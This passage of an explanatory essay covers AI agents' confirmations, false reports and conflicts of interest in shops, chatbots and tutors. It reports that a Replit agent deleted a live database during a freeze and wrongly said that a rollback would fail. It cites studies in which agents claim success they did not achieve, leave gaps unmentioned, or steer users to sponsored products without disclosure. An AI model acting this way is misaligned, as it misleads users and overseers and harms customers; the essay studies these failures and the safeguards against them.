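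Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most of the requests by default for many subscribers. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. In the experiment, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than a developer would be with her own database. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as it went on.

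People do read some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. A user has only one plan to review, compared with dozens of commands. She can also compare the plan's goal with what she wants, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and patience.

Operators can therefore make confirmations more useful by asking for them only before steps with serious consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. The prototype approved the routine 90 per cent of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person. A shop's agent could likewise look up an order without asking and stop before cancelling it. But a dangerous action can be mistaken for a routine one. Anthropic's check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous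 commands in the experiment, and in ordinary use nobody would have been asked to approve those. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The content of confirmation requests matters as much as their number. In a good request, the agent names what it will change and describes what the system will actually do, including to items the user didn't mention. It also states any cost or refund and its timing, whether the user can reverse the step later, and what the alternatives are. The agent that explained the hose order covered most of this in a few sentences, but it didn't say how much the user would get back or whether she could undo the cancellation.

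It also ended by asking whether she wanted to cancel the entire order or keep the other items, which she couldn't answer with a bare "yes". When she replied that she preferred to keep the other items, she showed that she had understood the rule, which is the kind of acceptance Clark and Brennan look for. The other agent took the cancellation for granted and asked only about the reason, so her "Yes, that's correct" didn't show whether she knew what she was cancelling.

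A confirmation can still be false if the language model writes all of it. The operator can reduce that risk by having the shop's ordinary software fill in the order number, items and amounts from the pending change, and hold the change until the user answers.

### When the agent's report is wrong

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). The agent's instructions also required it to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

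Lemkin had asked the agent to request confirmation, but nothing in the software forced it to wait for his answer. Replit responded by building safeguards that don't depend on the agent following instructions. It separated development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat without changing the code.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and run commands without permission. An agent's account of its own reasons may not be reliable, but this agent also got a plain fact wrong when it told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on a remedy that was available, and the false statement could have done him more harm than the deletion. The Register's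 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent had also faked data.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he had learned to challenge what such an agent says. That makes sense for a software entrepreneur, but a shop's customer usually can't check the database to see whether the agent is right.

Customer-service agents do make false reports of this kind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated service dialogues from eight families of models. Test software compared the database at the end of each dialogue with what it should have contained. In one example, the agent says it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline tasks they failed and about 47 per cent of the retail tasks they failed. Roughly one in ten of all airline and retail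 dialogues, including the successful ones, ended with a false claim that the job was done. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In telecom tasks, only 3 per cent of failures ended this way. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of things independently, which may have kept the agents' claims accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this and it differed from the others in other ways too. If the hypothesis is right, giving users a way to check would also make agents' reports more accurate.

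A second model that reads the dialogue is poor at detecting the agent's false claims. Advani tried five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83. If people could review only a tenth of the dialogues, the classifier would find 72 per cent of the false claims, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge, but half the dialogues it flagged would contain no false claim.

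Newer and more capable agents have the same problem on longer jobs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 1,140 runs. Each run asked a coding agent to review a collection of files and report how it had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs.

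An incomplete review does limited harm if the agent admits to it, but 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews were misleading. In 52.8 per cent, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, at 59 per cent, and one version of GPT-5.6 had the highest, at 96 per cent. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. A duty not to say anything false would therefore miss many of these cases, so agents also need a duty to report what they left undone.

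Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see what the false claims concealed. Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files.

The researchers made these tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to a two-minute request about a hose. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work, though that count includes many kinds of misbehaviour besides false reports.

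Records of real work show a similar problem with less dramatic results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent of them. Episodes became less common over time, but false reports made up a growing share. About nine in ten episodes led to extra work and lost trust rather than irreversible damage, so the Replit deletion was far from typical. However, the study could count only the false reports that developers noticed, and unnoticed ones are likely to be more harmful.

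Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, though they didn't test this. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident claim of success may earn a higher score than an honest account of partial work. OpenAI had earlier tried to correct false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

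*AgentDecept* (2026), a test of nine models, found that deceptive reports were concentrated in cases where someone in authority was pressuring the agent or where its tools and files were corrupted. In *DecepEval* (2026), an agent recognised that it hadn't finished revoking a set of login credentials, then reported that it had. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that gave confident answers even though their logs contained entries such as "Dose found: None".

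In all these cases the evidence of failure was already in the agent's records, so an operator doesn't have to rely on what the agent says it did. A shop can send the customer a completion notice drawn from its database, listing each item cancelled, the refund issued, anything she asked for that wasn't done, and how long she has to reverse the change. If the agent says it cancelled only the hose, she can check the notice to see whether the rest of her order is still there.

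## A recommendation: why this item was shown and who paid for it

An online shop puts a €180 tent at the top of a customer's page. If she asks why, the shop could truthfully give three answers: she looked at sleeping bags last week, the shop ranks products by how likely she is to buy them and how much it earns on each, and the manufacturer paid for the position.

If she knows which of her data the shop used, she can correct it, for example by saying that the sleeping bags were for her brother. If she knows the ranking criteria, she won't mistake the top position for a judgment of quality. From the payment, she learns that somebody else wanted her to see this tent. If the shop mentions only the sleeping bags, it says nothing false, but she may well conclude that the tent was chosen because it suits her.

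The payment creates a conflict of interest, which is a gain for the operator or a third party that could lead the agent to recommend something other than what is best for the user. The shop's own profit margin creates one too, even if no manufacturer pays.

### How a recommender picks an item

Collaborative filtering, the classic method, works from the behaviour of other customers. The recommender keeps a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, and most of the cells are empty. To predict how a customer would rate a tent she has never tried, it looks for people whose past ratings resemble hers and checks what they thought of the tent. A common version of the formula is:

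*p* = *m* + Σ *s*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / Σ |*s*ᵢ|

Here *p* is the predicted rating and *m* is the customer's average rating. For each similar customer *i*, *r*ᵢ is the rating they gave the tent, *m*ᵢ is their average rating, and *s*ᵢ measures how closely their past ratings match hers. Suppose Ana's average is 3 stars. Ben, whose similarity to her is 0.9, gave the tent one star more than his average. Carla, whose similarity is 0.3, gave it one star less than hers. The formula adds (0.9 − 0.3) / 1.2, or half a star, to Ana's average, so her predicted rating is 3.5.

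This calculation doesn't use the tent's weight or fabric. The shop can truthfully tell Ana that customers with similar taste tended to rate the tent above their own average, but not that it picked the tent for being light. Tintarev and Masthoff make the same distinction with films in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. The explanation "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer decide, even if the recommender used only other people's ratings.

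Many later recommenders replace the similar customers with learned numbers. In matrix factorisation, the software gives every customer and every product a short list of numbers. It predicts a customer's rating of a product by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and it adjusts the numbers until its predictions come close to the ratings it already has. An engineer can work out which past purchases affected Ana's score most, but the numbers have no labels, so a sentence saying she loves lightweight gear would be a guess at what they mean.

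A language-model recommender starts from a request, such as one for a two-person tent under €200. The operator's software typically adds standing instructions and perhaps some notes from earlier chats. The model then searches for products, reads the results and writes an answer. Its choice can depend on any of this and on what it learned about brands in training. The operator has a record of the request, the stored notes, the search results and any instruction to favour a sponsor, so it can report these truthfully. If the assistant adds that it chose the tent for its low weight, the operator can't tell from these records whether that was the real reason or just a plausible one.

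### Explanations that sell and explanations that help

One of the first experiments on these explanations used MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed 78 users 21 explanations for a recommended film, with the title hidden, and asked how likely they would be to go and see it. A simple bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad scored highest. A line about how often MovieLens had been right for that user also scored well. Some of the more elaborate statistical displays scored lower than no explanation.

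That experiment measured only how persuasive the explanations were, because nobody watched the film. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, tried to measure whether explanations helped people judge a book accurately. Participants rated a book from its explanation alone, then read about it on Amazon and rated it again. If the two ratings were close, the explanation had given them an accurate idea of the book. Charts of similar users' ratings, the kind that had persuaded people best at MovieLens, led participants to overrate the books. Participants judged more accurately when they saw keywords from the book's description, or their own earlier ratings that had led to the recommendation.

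A shop that tests its explanations by counting sales would therefore choose the chart. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims an explanation can have and warn that designers need to say which one they are testing.

| Aim | What the explanation does |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains how the system works |
| Scrutability | Lets users tell the system it is wrong |
| Trust | Increases users' confidence in the system |
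| Effectiveness | Helps users make good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Convinces users to try or buy |
| Efficiency | Helps users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Makes the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflicted in the book experiment, and Tintarev and Masthoff found in four studies of their own that satisfaction and effectiveness can conflict too. They wrote short descriptions of films and cameras, and personalised some by mentioning features the participant cared about. Participants rated each item from its description, then rated it again after reading reviews or, in the last study, after watching a short film. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

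| Study | Change of mind, general description | Change of mind, personalised | Liked the general description | Liked the personalised one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first study | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second study | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three studies, people preferred the personalised descriptions but changed their minds more after using them. The difference in how much they changed their minds was statistically significant only for cameras. The pattern disappeared in the fourth study, partly because the personalised descriptions named actors and directors whom few participants had heard of. Personalised descriptions may have led people to change their minds more because someone who reads that a film stars her favourite actor expects to love it, then finds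 that he has a small part.

The two researchers point out that the measure also has a weakness. A vague description tends to produce a middling first rating, which can't move very far. In the fourth study, the barest descriptions came out as the most effective, with an average change of 1.09, but participants who read them felt unable to rate the film in 29 per cent of cases.

Language models have made it easy to attach a tailored explanation to every item, so the conflict probably matters more now. There was little early research on these explanations. Said searched two years of computing literature for *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* (2025), found 232 articles and judged that only six directly addressed the subject.

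Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested whether customer reviews support the explanations written by six recommendation systems. They split the explanations into single statements and compared these with statements drawn from Amazon reviews. The explanations scored high on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reviews supported only 4 to 33 per cent of the individual statements, depending on the system and the type of product. Some of the unsupported statements may still have been true, since a reviewer doesn't mention everything about a product, but a shopper can't tell which ones.

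### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers all three answers about the tent, but in different places. Article 26 covers advertising on online platforms, including marketplaces and social networks. For each ad, the user must be able to see in real time that it is an ad, on whose behalf the platform is showing it and, if someone else paid for it, who paid. She must also be able to find through the ad the main reasons the platform showed it to her and how to change them. The article bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as their health, religion or sexual orientation.

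Article 27 requires platforms that use recommenders to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the most significant criteria behind their suggestions and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the screen where the ranked items appear. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Small firms are mostly exempt from Articles 26 and 27.

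The customer therefore gets more information about a tent if the manufacturer paid to have it shown, because she can then find out why she in particular saw the ad. If nobody paid, Article 27 gives her only a global explanation, in a document that few people open, and the shop doesn't have to tell her which of her purchases led to the recommendation. The right in the Austrian credit case wouldn't help her either, because it applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

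It is harder to say whether ranking items by the shop's profit margin counts as advertising. The Act defines an ad as something a platform shows in return for payment "specifically for promoting" it. A marketplace that takes a larger commission on some tents and ranks them higher probably isn't advertising them. But it would have to list commission among its ranking criteria under Article 27 if commission affects the ranking enough. A separate EU rule on unfair commercial practices requires traders to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking in search results.

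Platforms have responded in different ways. Meta publishes "system cards", which describe how Facebook and Instagram rank posts and what signals they use. TikTok has a menu item that gives reasons for showing a particular video. Both introduced feeds without profiling in 2023. X published much of the code behind its feed the same year. Most users can't read the code, and it was incomplete because X left out the trained model that does much of the ranking.

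The European Commission's first fine under the Act was for breaches of related duties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue ticks, its poor public archive of ads and its obstruction of researchers. Article 39 requires the archive, which lets outsiders look up who paid for which ads. In June 2025 the shopping site AliExpress had avoided a decision on its ads and recommenders by making binding commitments to be more transparent about both. In February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against Shein, another shopping site, partly over whether it discloses its main ranking criteria and offers an option without profiling.

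The clearest ruling on the choice of feed came in October 2025, when the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to save it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one and closed the app.

These rules don't fit chatbots well. Articles 26 and 27 apply to online platforms, which spread content from their users to the public, whereas a chatbot writes an answer for one person. If the law treats a chatbot's search function as a search engine, Article 38 and the duty to keep an ad archive can apply to it, but Articles 26 and 27 don't. ChatGPT's search feature, which could be classified this way, had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, according to OpenAI.

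### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, the company expanded them to a total of 89 countries and said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, may see ads, but people on more expensive plans don't. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages.

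According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads appear below ChatGPT's answer, visibly separate from it and labelled "sponsored". The label and the advertiser's name show users that the ad was paid for and who paid. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a menu item, "About this ad", that explains why a user is seeing the ad. The reasons can include the current conversation and, for users who leave personalisation on, their past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden. Personalised ads weren't available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

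OpenAI's two accounts of its ranking criteria differ. According to the launch post, when several advertisers competed, ChatGPT would first show the one most relevant to the chat. The help page lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. A user who read only the launch post could think the most relevant advertiser always wins, when a less relevant one may be able to outbid it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

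OpenAI's most important promise is that ads don't influence the answers. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape or rank what ChatGPT writes. ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT". If this separation holds, a user who asks which tent to buy gets an independent answer with an ad underneath, but she can't check whether it does. In March the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This shows that the ads didn't put users off, but not that the answers stayed independent.

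The separation also ends when she clicks an ad. In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which talk to the user on behalf of a business after she selects its ad. Within seconds she can go from an assistant that promises independent answers to one that a seller is paying for, and both reply in fluent, helpful prose. A label on the ad may not be enough to remind her of that difference throughout a ten-minute conversation, so the seller's agent should carry its own label.

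### Ads inside the answer

Other designs put the ad into the answer itself. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) looks for ways to do this without slowing the chatbot or disrupting the conversation. In its example, a family planning a trip to New York chats about attractions, then hotels, then transport, which creates openings for different advertisers. The paper aims to maximise "social welfare", which it defines as the combined benefit to the advertisers and the platform, leaving out any benefit to the family.

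People find such ads hard to spot. For *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies and gave it to 179 participants. Depending on the version, between 67 and 88 per cent noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised they were ads. Only 35 per cent felt comfortable that they could tell a chatbot's ads from the rest of its replies. Two versions showed a "sponsored" icon, and about half of their users said they hadn't noticed it.

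Participants also tended to ask the chatbot to change their ad settings instead of clicking on the disclosure. People used to getting information through conversation will probably look for this information there too. An assistant that recommends a tent should therefore be able to answer "Did anyone pay for this?" truthfully, just as it should answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The answer should come from the operator's payment records, because the model may not have that information.

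*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants for a website with airline sponsors. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models.

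In one experiment, a user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway. In a third, they told a general assistant to promote three payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, and then had a user describe money troubles.

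| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Raised the sponsored flight after the user had chosen another | 42% | 45% |
| When it did, described that flight more favourably | 52% | 71% |
| When it did, failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a payday lender to someone in financial distress | 96% | 100% |

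The fourth row matters most for disclosure. These models' instructions mentioned the sponsorship, yet the models usually left it out when they argued for the sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues nearly missed this. They first measured a concealment rate of 3 per cent, against about 96 per cent in the original study, because the model that graded the replies also read the private reasoning. When the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the grader counted it as telling the user. A tester can easily confuse what an agent has in its notes with what the user learns.

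The last row needs more caution. The researchers counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated that such miscounts inflated the figures by less than 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to be sure. The operator had also explicitly told the model to promote these lenders, which is less subtle than hinting at a sponsorship agreement.

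Under similar instructions, results for the flight ranged from 17 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Developers can therefore influence how far a model will go along with a sponsor. Most of the models in the test are small or old, so the averages are a poor guide to how the strongest current assistants behave.

Users could protect themselves by adding one sentence that asked for a neutral comparison table first. When they did, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1 per cent of the time and the OpenAI models never did. The table presumably works because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes it hard to recommend the more expensive of two similar flights directly underneath. An operator could build in the same step, whereas leaving it to users helps only those who already suspect a conflict of interest. But a table can't help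 someone in debt if every lender in it is a bad choice.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

The travel assistant was at least answering a question about travel, but an operator could also give its chatbot an aim unrelated to the user's request. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using the topic of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

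They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

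Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 0.034 effect, measured across the full set of questions, is barely statistically significant, and the 1-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

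The hidden version had few chances to persuade participants. Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of that group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues had added economics news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More mentions didn't seem to increase its influence. The third of participants who gave it the most openings had more than twice as many conversations that mentioned basic income as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

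This is reassuring about politics but less so about shopping. People seldom ask a chatbot about basic income, but a shopper who asks for a tent gives it a chance to influence her every time, and she has to buy something in the end. She may also have no existing opinion about tents to help her resist. The flight experiments are closer to her situation, and in them the models steered about half the time.

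Realising that a message is meant to persuade evidently doesn't cancel its effect. Participants in the study rated the open chatbot as much more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but the open chatbot still changed their minds.

People in the hidden-persuasion group suspected slightly more than the control group did that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they trusted it just as much. A shift that small in a group's average can't serve as a warning to any one user, especially since participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

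A user is entitled to know about such an instruction even if it moves her opinion by only a single point. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. The same method would work for sponsors. A tester could ask for a tent with and without the sponsorship in place and compare the recommendations.

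### Disclosing a conflict or forbidding it

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, argues that disclosure isn't enough. Its main example is Amazon's shopping agent. "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, buys products from other websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on the customer's whole shopping history. According to the brief, customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether it puts their interests ahead of Amazon's margins and advertisers.

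The brief proposes a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, since software can't be sued and has no money to pay damages. It would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with authority she has delegated, and initially in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have four obligations:

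1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and shared revenue.
2. Not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

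According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike what they read. An agent makes these conditions harder to meet because the user may never see the options it rejected and may have let it act without asking. If an AI travel agent books an affiliated hotel on its own and mentions the affiliation in the receipt, the user finds out after the decision has been made.

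The brief overstates the legal gap when it says that no requirements exist for disclosing conflicts of interest. It later cites US Federal Trade Commission guidelines that call for disclosing connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility, though it is unclear how regulators will apply them to agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

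A psychology experiment gives another reason to doubt that disclosure helps. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know.

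The researchers offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and tried to make up for it. They may also have felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. It is not known whether a language model behaves like this. But the operator's staff decide which sponsors to accept and how firmly to instruct the model, and they could easily come to feel that a "sponsored" label excuses a more aggressive instruction.

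Later work is more favorable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. Disclosure can therefore change the adviser's behavior even if it does little for the reader. An operator with other income may give up a referral fee if it has to disclose the fee every time, but one that depends on such fees is more likely to keep them and add a label.

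Forbidding conflicts altogether has drawbacks too. OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access, and a user who can't afford a subscription may prefer a good assistant with ads to a worse one without them. Anthropic, however, keeps advertising out of conversations with Claude, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. A ban on steering that "materially" harms users would also leave courts to decide how much worse a hotel has to be before the harm is material. Each user's loss might also be too small to sue over. The brief accepts that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough and calls for regulators to be involved.

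The better rule depends on who makes the choice. When a user picks from a list or reads an answer with an ad below it, she can still look elsewhere, so a clear label on the item may be enough. When the agent chooses and pays on its own, she can't see a label before the purchase, so the operator shouldn't let a sponsor affect the choice. Sponsors also shouldn't affect recommendations for products like payday loans, because a person in trouble may take whatever the assistant suggests.

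A useful label would also show the customer how much the sponsorship might cost her, which the word "sponsored" alone doesn't do. The people guessing at the coins knew that their adviser was biased but not by how much, so they couldn't correct for it. The assistant could tell her that the manufacturer paid for the €180 tent to appear first, and that the best match among the unpaid tents costs €130.

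## A tutoring system: explaining hints and holding back answers

Withholding answers is part of a tutoring system's service because it should help the student, whereas a shop that hides the fact that a recommendation was paid for harms the customer.

### How the software decides when to help

A common method of estimating what a student knows, Bayesian knowledge tracing, updates a probability after every answer. Suppose the software puts the chance that Maya has mastered two-step equations at 50 per cent. It assumes that students who have mastered them still slip 10 per cent of the time, and that students who haven't guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. If she gets the next exercise right, the estimate becomes:

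0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The software then slightly raises its estimate of the probability that the student knows the skill, because she may have learned something from the exercise. It keeps setting similar exercises until the estimate passes a threshold, often 95 per cent, and then moves on to a new skill. It may give a hint when she asks for one, makes a mistake or stops typing.

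Tutors built on language models often have no such number. The operator gives the model the exercise, the correct answer and some teaching instructions, and the model infers from the conversation what the student understands.

Suppose Maya gets stuck on 3*x* + 5 = 20. The tutor could disclose any of these things:

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer | *x* = 5 |
| A hint | Try removing the 5 from the left side first |
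| The reason for the hint | She divided too early in her last two attempts |
| Its estimate of her | A 40 per cent chance that she has mastered two-step equations |
| Its chance of being wrong | It sometimes rejects correct answers in an unusual form |

The answer and the hint are about algebra, while the rest of the information is about the tutor. Maya could learn to solve equations without knowing about the tutor, so researchers have had to test whether that information helps.

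### Telling students why they got a hint

In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues added explanations to a tutoring system for university students. The system teaches an algorithm for problems in which every item must be given a value without breaking any rules, such as fitting classes into a school timetable. Students explore the algorithm on a diagram, where they can step through it, let it run automatically, or reset it.

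The tutor uses students' actions with these controls to estimate how well they are learning. The researchers had sorted 110 earlier students into a higher-learning and a lower-learning group and extracted rules that distinguished the groups. Students in the higher group tended to pause to think after certain steps, while those in the lower group tended to reset frequently. A student's score for a group is the total weight of that group's rules she matches, divided by the total weight of all the group's rules. In the paper's example, one student matches rules worth 432 out of 1,383 for the lower group, a score of 0.31, and none for the higher group. The tutor therefore predicts that she will learn less and advises her to use the reset button less often.

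A button under the hint, labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", opens a window with three tabs explaining why she got the hint, why the tutor predicts lower learning, and where the rules come from. Further pages show how the software calculated her score and chose the hint. The software fills in these pages from its current data about her, so the explanations are faithful. They are incomplete because the researchers left out how the software found the groups and rules, to avoid overwhelming students.

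Of the 72 students, 25 never got a hint because the tutor judged that they didn't need one. Another 30 got hints with explanations they could open, and 17 got hints without explanations. Twenty-four of the 30 opened at least one explanation, and they looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, though individual averages ranged from under a second to more than two minutes.

These 24 students trusted the hints more than the 17 did, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. But they didn't learn measurably more: their scores rose by 49 per cent of the marks they had missed on a first test, against 45 per cent for the others. The result on trust may be too favourable, because the researchers left out six students who never opened an explanation. One of the six said he hadn't found the hint useful to begin with, and the comparison still included any students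 like him in the other group.

An average may also combine gains for some students with losses for others. Students low in conscientiousness, meaning less organised and diligent, tended to learn more with explanations, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints without being given a reason, while the others need one. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because the explanations contained so much text. Students high in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding thinking, spent the longest reading the explanations.

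The finding about conscientiousness is fragile. The researchers tested eleven traits separately, which gives a roughly 40 per cent chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck.

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reports a follow-up with students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If they closed it within 27 seconds, a message asked them to reconsider. Another 16 had only the original button. The first group looked at explanations for 34 seconds per hint and gained 70 per cent of the available marks, compared with 7 seconds and 20 per cent for the second group.

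That is a difference of 2.9 standard deviations, which is hard to believe from so few students. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which one-to-one human tutoring averaged 0.32. Everyone in the experiment also had the same traits, so it compared two interfaces for one kind of student and didn't test whether tailoring works better than opening the page for everybody. Students also soon paid less attention to the page, much as users of coding agents tire of approval requests. Most looked at it for between 5 and 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on.

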